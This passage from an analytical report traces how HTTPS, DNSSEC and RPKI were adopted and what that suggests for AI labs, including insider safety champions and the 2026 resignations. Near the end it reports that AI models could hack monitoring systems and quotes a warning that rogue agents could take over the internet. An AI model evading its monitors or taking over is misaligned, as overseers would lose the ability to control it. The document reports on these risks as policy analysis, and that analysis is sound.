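A stricter rule could have cut off many honest senders who hadn't yet set up the checks properly. Google tightened its treatment of unencrypted websites gradually for a similar reason. A lenient first rule gets senders started, but many domain owners have no new reason to adopt an enforced policy unless the mail providers later require one.

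### What made HTTPS spread

In 2015, between 30 and 45 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the type of device. By about 2020 the range was 95 to 99 per cent, and it has changed little since. Free certificates, browser pressure and the US federal mandate all arrived shortly before or during this rise, so the timing can't show how much each contributed.

The federal mandate probably contributed least. It covered government websites, which receive a small share of all visits. It may have encouraged other organisations, but the similar order on DMARC gives little reason to expect a strong effect. Most agencies under that order soon adopted DMARC, but more than half of popular domains still had no DMARC record years later.

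The best evidence that free and automatic certificates increased HTTPS adoption comes from Mirian and colleagues' comparison of hosting companies. In August 2017, HTTPS was more than three times as common among the less popular sites at Cloudflare as among those at GoDaddy, which charged extra for it, although every site faced the same search ranking rules and browser labels. Differences between the companies' customers may explain some of this gap, but browser pressure alone can't. Google had not yet extended its label to all unencrypted pages, so the comparison provides little evidence about the stronger pressure that came later.

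Price is a poor explanation for why large sites had not switched by 2015, because a company with millions of visitors could easily afford a $178 certificate. The work of converting a large site and a lack of attention may have been bigger obstacles. Google's experience with the last big users of unencrypted addresses suggests that a visible penalty, or the prospect of one, can get such sites to switch.

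The causes also depended on one another. Take the owner of the hobby site who values HTTPS at $30 a year and an hour of work at $50. Suppose a browser warning would drive away visitors worth another $40 to this owner, so that HTTPS is now worth $70:

| How the owner gets a certificate | Cost | Adopts without a warning? | Adopts with a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it and installs it by hand | $228 | No | No |
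| Gets it free and installs it by hand | $50 | No | Yes |
| Gets it free and automatically | $0 | Yes | Yes |

If certificates are free but the owner has to install them, adoption needs both the lower price and the warning, and whichever arrives second looks like the cause. Dividing the credit into percentages would give an answer that depends on which factor the calculation removes first, as it did when Gan divided the risk in an AI race.

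Free certificates also made the penalties easier to justify. Thompson and colleagues note that a certificate for a public site is now free and easy to get, and they exempt the private sites where it isn't. Browsers would have met much more resistance if they had driven visitors away from small sites until the owners paid $178 a year for a certificate.

My best guess is that free and automatic certificates did most for small sites, while browser pressure mattered more for large ones. Large sites receive a disproportionate share of visits, so browser pressure looks more important when we count page loads, whereas counting websites gives more weight to small ones and therefore to free certificates.

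### Is it still voluntary?

This report counts adoption under private pressure as voluntary, but how much choice site owners have varies widely. An owner in 2014 could ignore a slightly lower search ranking, but one whose visitors see a full-page warning in March 2027 will lose much of the audience unless they replace the certificate. A business that depends on its website has hardly more choice in that case than it would under a legal requirement.

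A gatekeeper's power still has limits that a law doesn't have. Chrome's users can switch off the HTTPS warning or choose another browser, so Google has a reason to avoid penalties that annoy them. These limits protect site owners less, because the owner of a small site has no say in Chrome's rules or in which browser visitors use.

When a supplier turns on a technique by default, most adopters make no decision. Providers made the decision for most of the 337,000 sites that used post-quantum key exchange in March 2026, so that total doesn't show how many sites chose it voluntarily. Cloudflare's decision was fully voluntary, because it moved years before any deadline and before most browsers could benefit. An explanation of why the technique spread so fast has to start with the motives of a few such companies.

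AI labs are more like Cloudflare than like its customers. When a lab builds an alignment method into a model, everyone who uses the model gets it without choosing it. Defaults can therefore spread a method from one lab to millions of users very quickly, but they can't make the lab adopt it. The lab needs its own reason to do that, or has to depend on somebody who can penalise it for refusing.

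## When many parties must move together: signed domain names and signed routes

No single company can switch on DNSSEC or RPKI the way Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key exchange, because some organisations have to sign records and others have to check them. Both were rare in 2015. DNSSEC still is, but RPKI now covers about 70 per cent of routes.

### What has to happen before DNSSEC protects anyone

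Suppose a Dutch bank wants to protect its name, which ends in .nl. Five parties have to act:

1. The registry, which runs the .nl part of the directory, signs its own entries. The root of the directory, which lists all such endings, has carried signatures since 2010.
2. The bank asks for DNSSEC, unless its suppliers switch it on by default.
3. The DNS host, whose servers answer questions about the bank's name, creates a key and signs the bank's entries. It has to renew the signatures before they expire.
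4. The registrar, which sold the bank its name, sends a fingerprint of the key to the registry, and the registry publishes it under its own signature.
5. The customer's lookup server, which the customer's internet provider usually runs, follows the signatures from the root down to the bank's entry. If one of them fails, it returns an error instead of an address.

If everyone does this correctly, the customer sees the same page as before. If the host lets a signature expire, the page stops loading for customers of providers that check signatures, but still loads for everyone else. Those customers then blame their provider. *Bang for buck* (2018), an analysis of the Dutch market on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, puts the average cost of a helpdesk call at €50, so a thousand calls about one broken site would cost €50,000. Adopting DNSSEC would also cost a large provider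 €200,000 to €300,000, mostly to train staff and change procedures, and customers wouldn't pay more for it.

Such failures are now much less likely. The share of .nl names with faulty signatures fell from about 4 per cent to 0.0012 per cent after the registry began monitoring them, but providers still considered DNSSEC risky.

One missing step makes the others useless. Pakistan's registry has signed .pk, but a scan of 158,561 names on 11 October found only one with a complete chain, according to CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*. Another 1,230 had signatures but no fingerprint at the registry (step 4).

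Some country registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated that step by collecting the fingerprint themselves, so the registrar has nothing to do. Registries for generic endings can't do this without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the directory. Those endings include .com, which alone accounts for 42 per cent of the world's domain names. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), small differences between the existing systems are holding up automation at these registries.

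### Signing and checking today

Estimates of how widely DNSSEC has spread depend on whether they measure the checking of signatures or the signing of domains. In 2025, lookup servers that check signatures handled 36 per cent of users' queries, but only 7 per cent of domains had a complete chain of signatures, according to figures from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen that CircleID quotes. Among 209 million generic names, Whisper Security counts 4.7 per cent as signed.

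Popular names are more likely to be signed. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.4 per cent of queries to Cloudflare's public lookup service in September 2026 were for signed names. But only 0.54 per cent of queries were validated end to end, because few names are signed and few of the devices that send queries request signatures.

In Ozment and Schechter's model, signing should become more worthwhile as more users check signatures, and checking should become more worthwhile as more domains are signed. There is little evidence of this in Ghana, where about 99 per cent of users have lookup servers that can check signatures, but the country's own domain ending, .gh, remains unsigned (CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*). An internet provider can start checking without considering local domain owners, for instance by sending its customers' queries to a large public lookup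 service that already checks signatures.

Domain owners' wishes don't seem to drive signing either. CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* covers 257 million generic names and finds signing concentrated at DNS hosts that switch it on by default. Registrars, which sell domain names, have to offer DNSSEC, but only 9.5 per cent of the 698 in another study had signed their own names (CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*).

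### Registries that paid for signing

In 2015 the Dutch registry, SIDN, began giving registrars a discount for every signed name, having seen similar schemes work in Sweden and the Czech Republic. By April 2018, 49 per cent of .nl names were signed, and the share later passed half, as it did in Sweden, the Czech Republic and Norway. Hardly anyone signed names in .com, .net, .org and .info, where nobody paid them to do so (SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*).

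Norway's registry introduced DNSSEC at the end of 2014 and treated it as an upgrade that domain owners didn't need to know about. It changed its contract so that registrars could sign names without asking the owners. It also paid for a two-day course and added DNSSEC to its free software for registrars. For two years, and once more in December 2017, it gave registrars 10 per cent off the annual fee for each name that had stayed signed all year.

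A large share of Norwegian domain names were signed within a few months, and the share held after the discounts stopped. Ten registrars accounted for 98.4 per cent of the signed names in September 2018, so the registry had needed to persuade only a few companies. Similarly, a few hosting companies account for most of the web's post-quantum encryption.

SIDN concludes that discounts were the main cause, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a discount scheme. The registries that paid were also unusually active in other ways. The Dutch, Swedish and Czech registries helped to develop the DNSSEC standard, and the Dutch and Czech ones supported free software for it. The comparison with .com shows that a registry's effort matters, but it can't separate the effect of the discounts from that of the training and tools.

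When the registrar TransIP switched on DNSSEC to earn the Dutch discount for .nl names, signing also rose in .com and .eu, where it earned nothing extra. The main obstacle for TransIP was probably the one-off work of setting up the system, because after that, signing another name cost almost nothing. That would also explain why Norwegian registrars kept signing names after their discounts ended.

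DNSSEC cost much more for customers who had to ask for it. At the Dutch telecoms company KPN, a domain name cost €3.96 a year and DNSSEC another €20. GoDaddy included it only in a package that cost €35 extra. *Bang for buck* also points out that most domain owners can't tell whether a registrar offers it.

The same analysis predicted in 2018 that Dutch internet providers would not start checking signatures soon, because doing so could only hurt them. KPN later started checking them for all its broadband and mobile customers, which covered 30 to 40 per cent of Dutch internet users at once. The large number of signed Dutch names may have encouraged KPN, as the model would predict, but SIDN doesn't give the company's reasons.

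### Why browsers passed on DANE

DANE would have given website owners a direct reason to sign their domain names, because they would no longer have needed a certificate from an outside authority. A site would publish its key in its own signed directory entry, and the browser would compare that key with the one the site presents. DANE would also have fixed a weakness in HTTPS. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and a corrupt or careless one can issue a false certificate for any site. With DANE, the browser would instead rely on the chain of signatures from the root.

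Browser makers never added support for DANE. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Geoff Huston, the registry's chief scientist, gives several reasons. A browser normally can't tell whether its lookup server has checked the signatures, so it would have to check them itself, which takes extra queries and delays the page. A 2021 standard would have avoided that delay by letting the website send all the necessary signatures at the start of the connection. But by then certificate authorities were so well established that switching to DANE didn't look worthwhile. Huston thinks DANE might have won if it had arrived in the mid-1990s.

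Free certificates probably weakened the case for DANE further. In 2012 DANE could have saved a site owner the price of a certificate, but Let's Encrypt later offered the same saving without any change to browsers. Browser makers would also have had to keep supporting certificates for the great majority of sites, which had no DNSSEC. Huston writes as an outsider, so his account is better evidence about the technical obstacles than about how the browser companies weighed them.

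DANE does have a use in email, where a mail server can publish its key in the directory to signal that other servers should require an encrypted connection. Mail servers can adopt this without waiting for browsers, but it still depends on DNSSEC.

### Should engineers give up on DNSSEC?

Huston argues for dropping DNSSEC in its current form. Its first standard appeared in 1997, eight years before the version now in use, and the companies behind the busiest domain names, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, still don't sign them. HTTPS already confirms that the browser has reached the right site, and the website and browser both do the work and get the benefit. DNSSEC burdens many third parties, and its signatures make answers so large that they sometimes have to be sent by a slower method.

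One reader added that criminals do just as well with or without DNSSEC, so its adopters go to the trouble of stopping an attack that hardly anyone uses. *Bang for buck* likewise found few known cases of the relevant attacks. They may be rare, or victims may not recognise them.

Defenders reply that the directory holds much more than website addresses, including the records that mail servers use to detect forgeries and the codes that certificate authorities use to test who controls a domain. Another reader pointed to European countries where most names are signed, most users' lookup servers check the signatures, and it "just works OK". CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026) argues that the technology's reputation rests on problems from a decade ago.

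The best argument from DNSSEC's defenders is that HTTPS depends on the domain name directory. An attacker who feeds a false entry to a certificate authority may be able to pass its test and get a certificate for somebody else's site. Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check the signatures on names that have them. The owner of a signed name therefore gains some protection even if no visitor's lookup server checks signatures, which makes DNSSEC easier to deploy gradually than it used to be.

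The new rule also adds a risk for those who sign. Realtime Register warned its customers that a DNSSEC error now blocks the certificate at DigiCert, a large certificate authority. An owner who signs carelessly may therefore be unable to renew, a risk that owners who never signed don't face. For an ordinary website, Huston's view of the drawbacks and benefits still looks right. For a bank or a large mail provider, the extra protection may well be worth the work, but neither side has measured how many attacks it would prevent.

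### The two halves of RPKI

In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to its addresses. A larger network passed the announcement on, and traffic to YouTube from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours. RPKI is meant to stop this kind of accident.

Networks compare each announcement they receive with the address holder's signed record of who may make it. An announcement is *valid* if it agrees with a record and *invalid* if it contradicts one. Many address blocks have no record. A network that filters announcements discards only the invalid ones, so it can still reach address holders who haven't signed.

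A record protects its owner only if other networks filter, and filtering catches little if few owners have published records. Filtering is riskier than publishing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators often put off filtering because they fear dropping legitimate traffic or have old, incompatible systems. Publishing a record usually requires only filling in a form on the website of the regional address registry, which can also manage the keys.

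In *Is Secured Routing a Market Failure?*, Huston answered yes, arguing that partial adoption leaves a network no better off because an unsigned announcement, like an unsigned email, may be false or genuine. This is right for address blocks without a signed record. But once a block has one, an announcement of it by any other network is invalid, even if the rest of the internet has signed nothing. The owner therefore benefits as soon as a few important networks filter out invalid announcements.

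Huston's other objection has held up better. An attacker can announce a false path that ends with the correct network, and the check accepts it because only the end of the path is covered. A protocol called BGPsec can protect the whole path, but its protection stops at the first network that doesn't take part. A newer type of record, ASPA, describes which networks may carry traffic for which others. About 0.5 per cent of networks have one, according to AVSISP's *Signing Your Prefixes Is the Easy Half* (2026). For now, RPKI mainly stops mistakes and crude attacks.

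### How RPKI passed half of routes

RPKI started slowly too. *RiPKI* (Wählisch, Maennel and colleagues, 2015) checked a million popular websites and found that records covered only 6 per cent of their servers' address blocks. Sixteen content delivery networks, including Cloudflare and Akamai, operated 199 networks but had published four records in total, all from one company.

Few networks filtered either. *SoK* (Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner, 2024) cites a 2016 study which found that at most 3 of the 100 largest internet providers filtered, and a later one that put the share of all networks at 27 per cent or more. The studies used different methods and samples, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

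By the start of 2025, half of all routes in IPv4, the older addressing system, were valid, roughly triple the share five years earlier (Belson, 2025, *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*). IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) finds that the valid share of all routes rose from 54.0 per cent in September 2025 to 70.3 per cent a year later.

Much of that jump came from China. Between April and July 2026, the national registry published records for the country's big carriers, and China's coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent (Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*). One file grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. It isn't clear whether the carriers asked for this or the authorities required it, so it may not count as voluntary adoption. Outside China, the share of IPv4 addresses covered rose from 58.0 to 63.2 per cent, a slightly smaller increase than the year before.

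Filtering now has a visible effect. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public archives could see each route:

| Type of route | Routers that see a typical one |
|---|---|
| Valid | 596 |
| No record | 595 |
| Invalid | 2 |

A gap this large is hard to explain without filtering, though some invalid routes might not have spread far anyway, for instance because a network meant them for its own use. The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* gives most of the credit to the tier-1 networks, the few very large ones that connect the others. When they reject a route, it can't easily reach the rest of the internet, which also protects networks that don't filter.

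In January 2024 a hacker got into the registry account of the Spanish provider Orange España, whose password was "ripeadmin", and altered its records so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Other networks rejected those routes, and Orange España's customers lost service. Kentik (2025) notes that the outage was possible only because so many networks had begun to filter out invalid routes.

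Over the same years, registries also made it easier to publish records, and Cloudflare, which had none in 2015, became a vocal supporter and set up a public page where people can test whether their provider filters. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation from the North American registry, lists education, outreach and requirements by service providers as reasons for the growth. The US communications regulator also proposed rules on routing security in 2024.

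Regional figures give a rough check on how much US policy mattered. In *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*, Hermoso shows that since February 2025 the share of valid IPv4 routes has risen by about 10 percentage points in North America, 18 in Africa, and 2 in Europe and the Middle East, where it was already 74 per cent. US policy may have contributed to the North American rise, but it can hardly explain the larger one in Africa.

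### A simulated tipping point

*Let the Market Drive Deployment*, a 2011 paper by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, proposed a way to make secure routing spread by itself, years before most of this growth. It considered systems that check the whole path, using keys that RPKI would provide. Such a check works only if every network on the path takes part, so early adopters get little security from it. The proposal therefore gives internet providers a different reason to adopt, which is to win traffic they can charge for.

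The strategy has three parts. When two routes are otherwise equally good, a network that has adopted the system chooses the secure one. Providers set up a simple version for their small customers, because 85 per cent of networks have no customers of their own and little reason to spend money on the system. Governments or industry groups persuade a few large networks to adopt it first.

In one example from the simulation, two providers both connect the large network Sprint to the same small customer. Their routes are equally good, and Sprint happens to use the first provider. The second adopts secure routing, sets it up for the customer too, and takes over the traffic. After losing traffic in several such contests, the first provider also adopts secure routing.

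Gill and colleagues simulated this on a map of 36,000 real networks. They started with ten early adopters (five content companies and five tier-1 networks) and assumed that a provider would adopt if doing so raised the traffic it carried for customers by more than 5 per cent. In the first round 548 providers adopted, and by the end 85 per cent of all networks had adopted. Most providers then carried about as much traffic as at the start, since security no longer set them apart. Those that never adopted had lost 13 per cent of their traffic on average.

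The result depends on a low cost of adoption. If providers needed a gain of 50 per cent before they would adopt, 200 large early adopters would bring in 53 per cent of networks, nearly all of them small customers whose providers had set up the security for them. The choice of early adopters also mattered, since at higher costs the five best-connected networks had more influence than 200 random ones. In one version of the model, some providers gained by switching the security off again.

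Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, objected that the simulation got the business of internet providers wrong. Carrying traffic between providers often costs more than it brings in, so providers have tried to get rid of traffic rather than attract it. Bush expected security to be the real motive for adoption, and thought the greatest obstacle was the power RPKI would give the address registries over everyone's routes.

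The full prediction remains untested because no group of large networks has started to check whole paths in this way. The spread of the simpler check supports part of the prediction, since a few well-connected networks had a very large influence and small networks joined more easily once somebody else did most of the work.

Attracting traffic does not seem to have been the motive, however. Networks that filter generally treat a route without a record just like a valid one, and IPinfo's figures show that the two spread equally far. Publishing a record therefore doesn't attract traffic the way it would under the tie-breaking rule. There is also little sign of a tipping point, which should have sped up RPKI's growth. Outside China, the share of addresses covered has been rising by a steady five percentage points or so a year.

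### What separates the two cases

DNSSEC and RPKI both have a circular incentive, and both can take a site offline if somebody makes a mistake in a signed record, so these shared traits can't explain why DNSSEC stalled and RPKI didn't. Three differences between them seem more important.

RPKI solves a problem that HTTPS doesn't. If a forged DNS record sends a browser to the wrong server, HTTPS detects the problem because that server can't present the right certificate. DNSSEC would detect the forgery earlier, but the user would still get an error. HTTPS also detects the wrong server when a false route leads to it, but it can't restore the connection to the real one. A network that uses RPKI to discard the false route can keep using the true one, so the service stays reachable.

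RPKI also needs far fewer organisations to sign. There are about 75,000 networks but roughly 380 million domain names, an estimate based on .com's 159 million names and 42 per cent share. Large DNS hosts could sign many of these names by default, but a host often has to wait for a separate registrar to pass on the fingerprint.

An address registry can do nearly all the signing for its members, as China's did in a few months. A domain registry can sign only its own part of the directory, but it can offer discounts and training to the companies that control the rest. Where registries did this, a few of those companies were enough to get half of all names signed.

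The evidence isn't enough to tell how much each difference matters. DNSSEC may have stalled because it offers most owners too little or because it involves too many parties, and in either case few people would sign without help. The discounts show that the parties can coordinate at a modest cost, but registrars could sign Norwegian names without the owners' knowledge, so the discounts don't show that owners want their names signed.

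It is hard to tell what drove the adoption of RPKI, mainly because large networks began to filter at the same time as registries improved their tools, Cloudflare campaigned and governments took an interest. Each of these may have encouraged the others. Filtering by the tier-1 networks clearly explains why invalid routes no longer spread. It is less clear that filtering persuaded others to publish records, because there is no region for comparison that had the better tools and the publicity but not the filtering.

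## Champions inside and outside the adopting organisations

Costs and incentives explain why a hosting company would use free, automatic certificates, but not why anyone would build a service to give them away. Companies that charged $178 for a certificate had no reason to build one, and nobody else had built one for the whole web before Let's Encrypt. Money wasn't the main obstacle. At $178 each, a host with 20,000 sites would have paid more for one year's certificates than Let's Encrypt spent on its entire service in 2019.

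Ozment and Schechter's model takes each user's cost and benefit as given. A champion tries to change them for other people and usually gets little of the benefit. What champions can achieve depends a lot on what they control. Some build a resource that all adopters can share, some work inside a company and can change its product, and others can only try to persuade people.

### How Let's Encrypt began

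In 2012 two groups were separately trying to automate certificates. Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, led a group developing a protocol for issuing and renewing them. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led a team working on a free certificate authority at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Aas and colleagues recount that the groups heard about each other and merged in May 2013.

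That month they founded ISRG to run the service. They chose a non-profit because an organisation with no owners and no profit motive seemed more likely to serve the public reliably over the long term. A commercial owner might have started charging once millions of sites depended on it.

Their certificates would be useless unless browsers trusted them. Browsers trust an authority through its *root*, a master certificate used to verify all the others, and it can take years for a new root to be accepted everywhere. The founders first tried to buy an existing root, which they expected to cost between $1 million and $8 million. They made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

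In October 2014 they instead reached an agreement with IdenTrust, whose root Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust would *cross-sign* Let's Encrypt's certificate, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust would also accept the new authority. IdenTrust also had data centres that met the audit requirements. The major browsers and operating systems did not all accept ISRG's own root until August 2018, so the agreement may have saved almost three years.

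ISRG had no full-time employee until April 2015, eight months before the service opened. Most of the early work came from people whom other organisations employed:

- Richard Barnes of Mozilla and Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of EFF, with a contractor, began writing the authority's software.
- Aas and another Mozilla employee led the work on the servers, with help from engineers at Cisco and IdenTrust.
- Staff at Michigan and EFF wrote the first client, which became Certbot.
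- Aas and two people from outside these organisations negotiated the root agreement and signed up the first sponsors.

Major funders later had representatives on ISRG's board, alongside people from universities and public-interest groups.

The employers were in effect paying a subsidy. At least one of them, Mozilla, had something to gain, since more encrypted websites would protect Firefox's users, but users of every other browser got the same benefit.

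It is hard to know what would have happened without these founders. Two groups had much the same idea at about the same time, which suggests that no single person was indispensable. But both groups came from non-profits and a university, not from the companies that sold certificates. The founders probably had more effect on when a free service arrived and how open it was than on whether one arrived at all.

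### Insiders who can change the product

Champions inside and outside WhatsApp worked together to encrypt its messages. Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, had developed the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had the power to adopt the protocol, and Open Whisper Systems helped to build it in. The work began in 2014, and by April 2016 the protocol protected every message by default for more than a billion users.

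Commercial incentives alone don't explain WhatsApp's decision to adopt end-to-end encryption very well. Facebook had owned WhatsApp since 2014, but it didn't make end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats in Messenger until December 2023. The comparison isn't perfect, because Messenger let people use several devices and kept their message history on its servers, which made encryption harder to add. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton also put $50 million into a foundation for Signal in 2018, after leaving WhatsApp.

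Google's staff had similar control over Chrome, but they also did slow work that changing its defaults could not replace, such as contacting the equipment manufacturers and website owners whose systems hindered adoption.

The dispute over certificate lifetimes shows how much an insider's position matters. In 2017, certificate authorities voted down a Google engineer's proposal for a 398-day limit. In 2020, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the authorities complied. The reasons for the limit had hardly changed, but this time a browser maker enforced it.

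### Conviction without leverage

Champions of successful technologies often become famous, so it is easy to overestimate how much champions matter. A historian of Let's Encrypt will look for its founders, but few people write about protocols that hardly anyone adopted, even if their supporters worked just as hard.

DNSSEC shows that committed supporters are not always enough to get a technique widely adopted. Its supporters have kept working on it since the 1990s, but most domain names are still unsigned because signing offers most owners little benefit and requires several parties to act.

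DNSSEC's champions did much better where they could offer registrars financial incentives. The national registries that paid registrars to sign domain names got around half of their names signed, while .com, which had no such scheme, stayed almost entirely unsigned.

The registries and the seven-year gap between WhatsApp and Messenger suggest that a champion's conviction matters mainly when it comes with control over a price, a default or a shared resource. Both comparisons are also evidence against the idea that people remember champions only because their cause succeeded, since we would then expect adoption to be about the same whether or not champions had leverage. However, both have other possible explanations, and they are a tiny sample of well-known cases.

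### A few people inside an AI lab

Like WhatsApp's developers, some AI lab staff can build a safeguard directly into a product. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued in his essay *Ten people on the inside* that a few such people could remove much of the risk by applying techniques that need few resources. These techniques require little from management and no real sacrifice from the company, so a small team may be able to introduce them even if most of their colleagues aren't interested.

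Shlegeris has since become more doubtful. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thinks this kind of work is reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction. But he is now "less into this theory of change" and more in favour of pushing companies to accept larger costs. He also worries that looking at safety from a company's viewpoint has led him to think too much about what people with weak influence can do.

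Employees whom the company wants to keep can ask for more expensive measures. Shlegeris describes a negotiation in which valuable employees threaten to quit, perhaps only implicitly, and the company makes concessions up to some total cost. Suppose a lab would give up 1 per cent of its computing power to keep a group of researchers. If the researchers choose how to use it, they can pick whatever they think reduces risk the most. They can also see whether the lab keeps its promise, because they work there.

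This works less well if the employees who complain haven't thought much about the risks. The company then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. For example, a monitoring system and a new ethics committee might cost the same, while the monitoring removes ten times as much risk. If most staff would be happier with the committee, the company will probably set it up instead.

Techniques that are easy to add may also stop working. One reader of Shlegeris's essay pointed out that many monitoring systems are open to attack, and that AI models are getting better at hacking. So a safeguard that a few people can add today may be too weak for the models the lab builds next year.

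### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to race, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

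Coxon worked on pre-training, not safety, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company's technology for money. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was concerned about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

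Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but, unlike Coxon, chose to stay. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI much more capable than any human.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company was moving too fast to take enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn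 from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's policy of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A small team can't easily fix this with techniques that take little effort to adopt, because the problem is the pace of the whole company. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models.

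### What staff pressure has achieved

The clearest evidence that employees can change an AI company's decisions comes from 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

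In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The staff had great leverage because almost all of them wanted the same thing, but they used it to overrule the board, which was supposed to hold the chief executive to the company's mission. Strong staff influence therefore doesn't necessarily favour caution.

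Employees acted together again in July 2026, when 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. Senior leaders also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement included no requests to the signatories' own employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such measures voluntarily before the government got involved.

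Coxon's post about his resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global AI slowdown in a 3,800-word essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman later backed the plan.

The resignation may not have caused the essay, despite the timing, because Amodei had other reasons to write it. His co-founder had signed the July statement, and a series of incidents had already raised concern about AI agents. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, Amodei warns that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than his views. Calling for a slowdown also requires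 a company to give up much less than slowing down would.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of what insiders can do. The company shelved the model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Robinson's essay appeared later that week, so it can't have caused the cancellation. The people who designed and ran the tests presumably had some influence, although management made the decision.

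### Whether to stay or leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on reducing its risks, calls on safety-minded staff to leave. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship.

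Bengio also warns that people are bad at judging their own reasons for staying. For years he dismissed colleagues' concerns about AI because he wanted to continue the research he loved. He quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among lab staff, who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position may overestimate how much their work helps.

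Bengio offers an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He is also recruiting, so he has an interest in what researchers decide. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher should compare a particular job at LawZero with a particular job at a lab, not with the lab's behaviour as a whole.

Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton believes that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety, and that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what the labs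 are doing. Outside evaluators can help with both problems if they make safety easier to see and so change the companies' incentives.

Shlegeris is more cautious about outside pressure. He argues that evaluators have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and that the company will then concentrate on satisfying the evaluators. Someone inside may know about a more serious problem that is hard to demonstrate to anyone else.

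The worry about less conscientious replacements is a weak reason to stay if the next person would do the job equally well. But leaving could do harm if that person would skip a test or ignore a warning. One resignation does little to slow a company with thousands of employees, whereas several hundred people leaving at once would be much harder to replace. If only the most cautious people leave, though, their former colleagues will make decisions with less resistance.

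The effect of a departure also depends on what kind of work stops. When a pre-training researcher such as Coxon leaves, the lab loses someone who made its models more capable. When a safety researcher leaves, it loses some of its safety work, unless that work mainly helped it to release models faster. Departing staff can even add to the race by starting a competitor, as some of OpenAI's did when they founded Anthropic.

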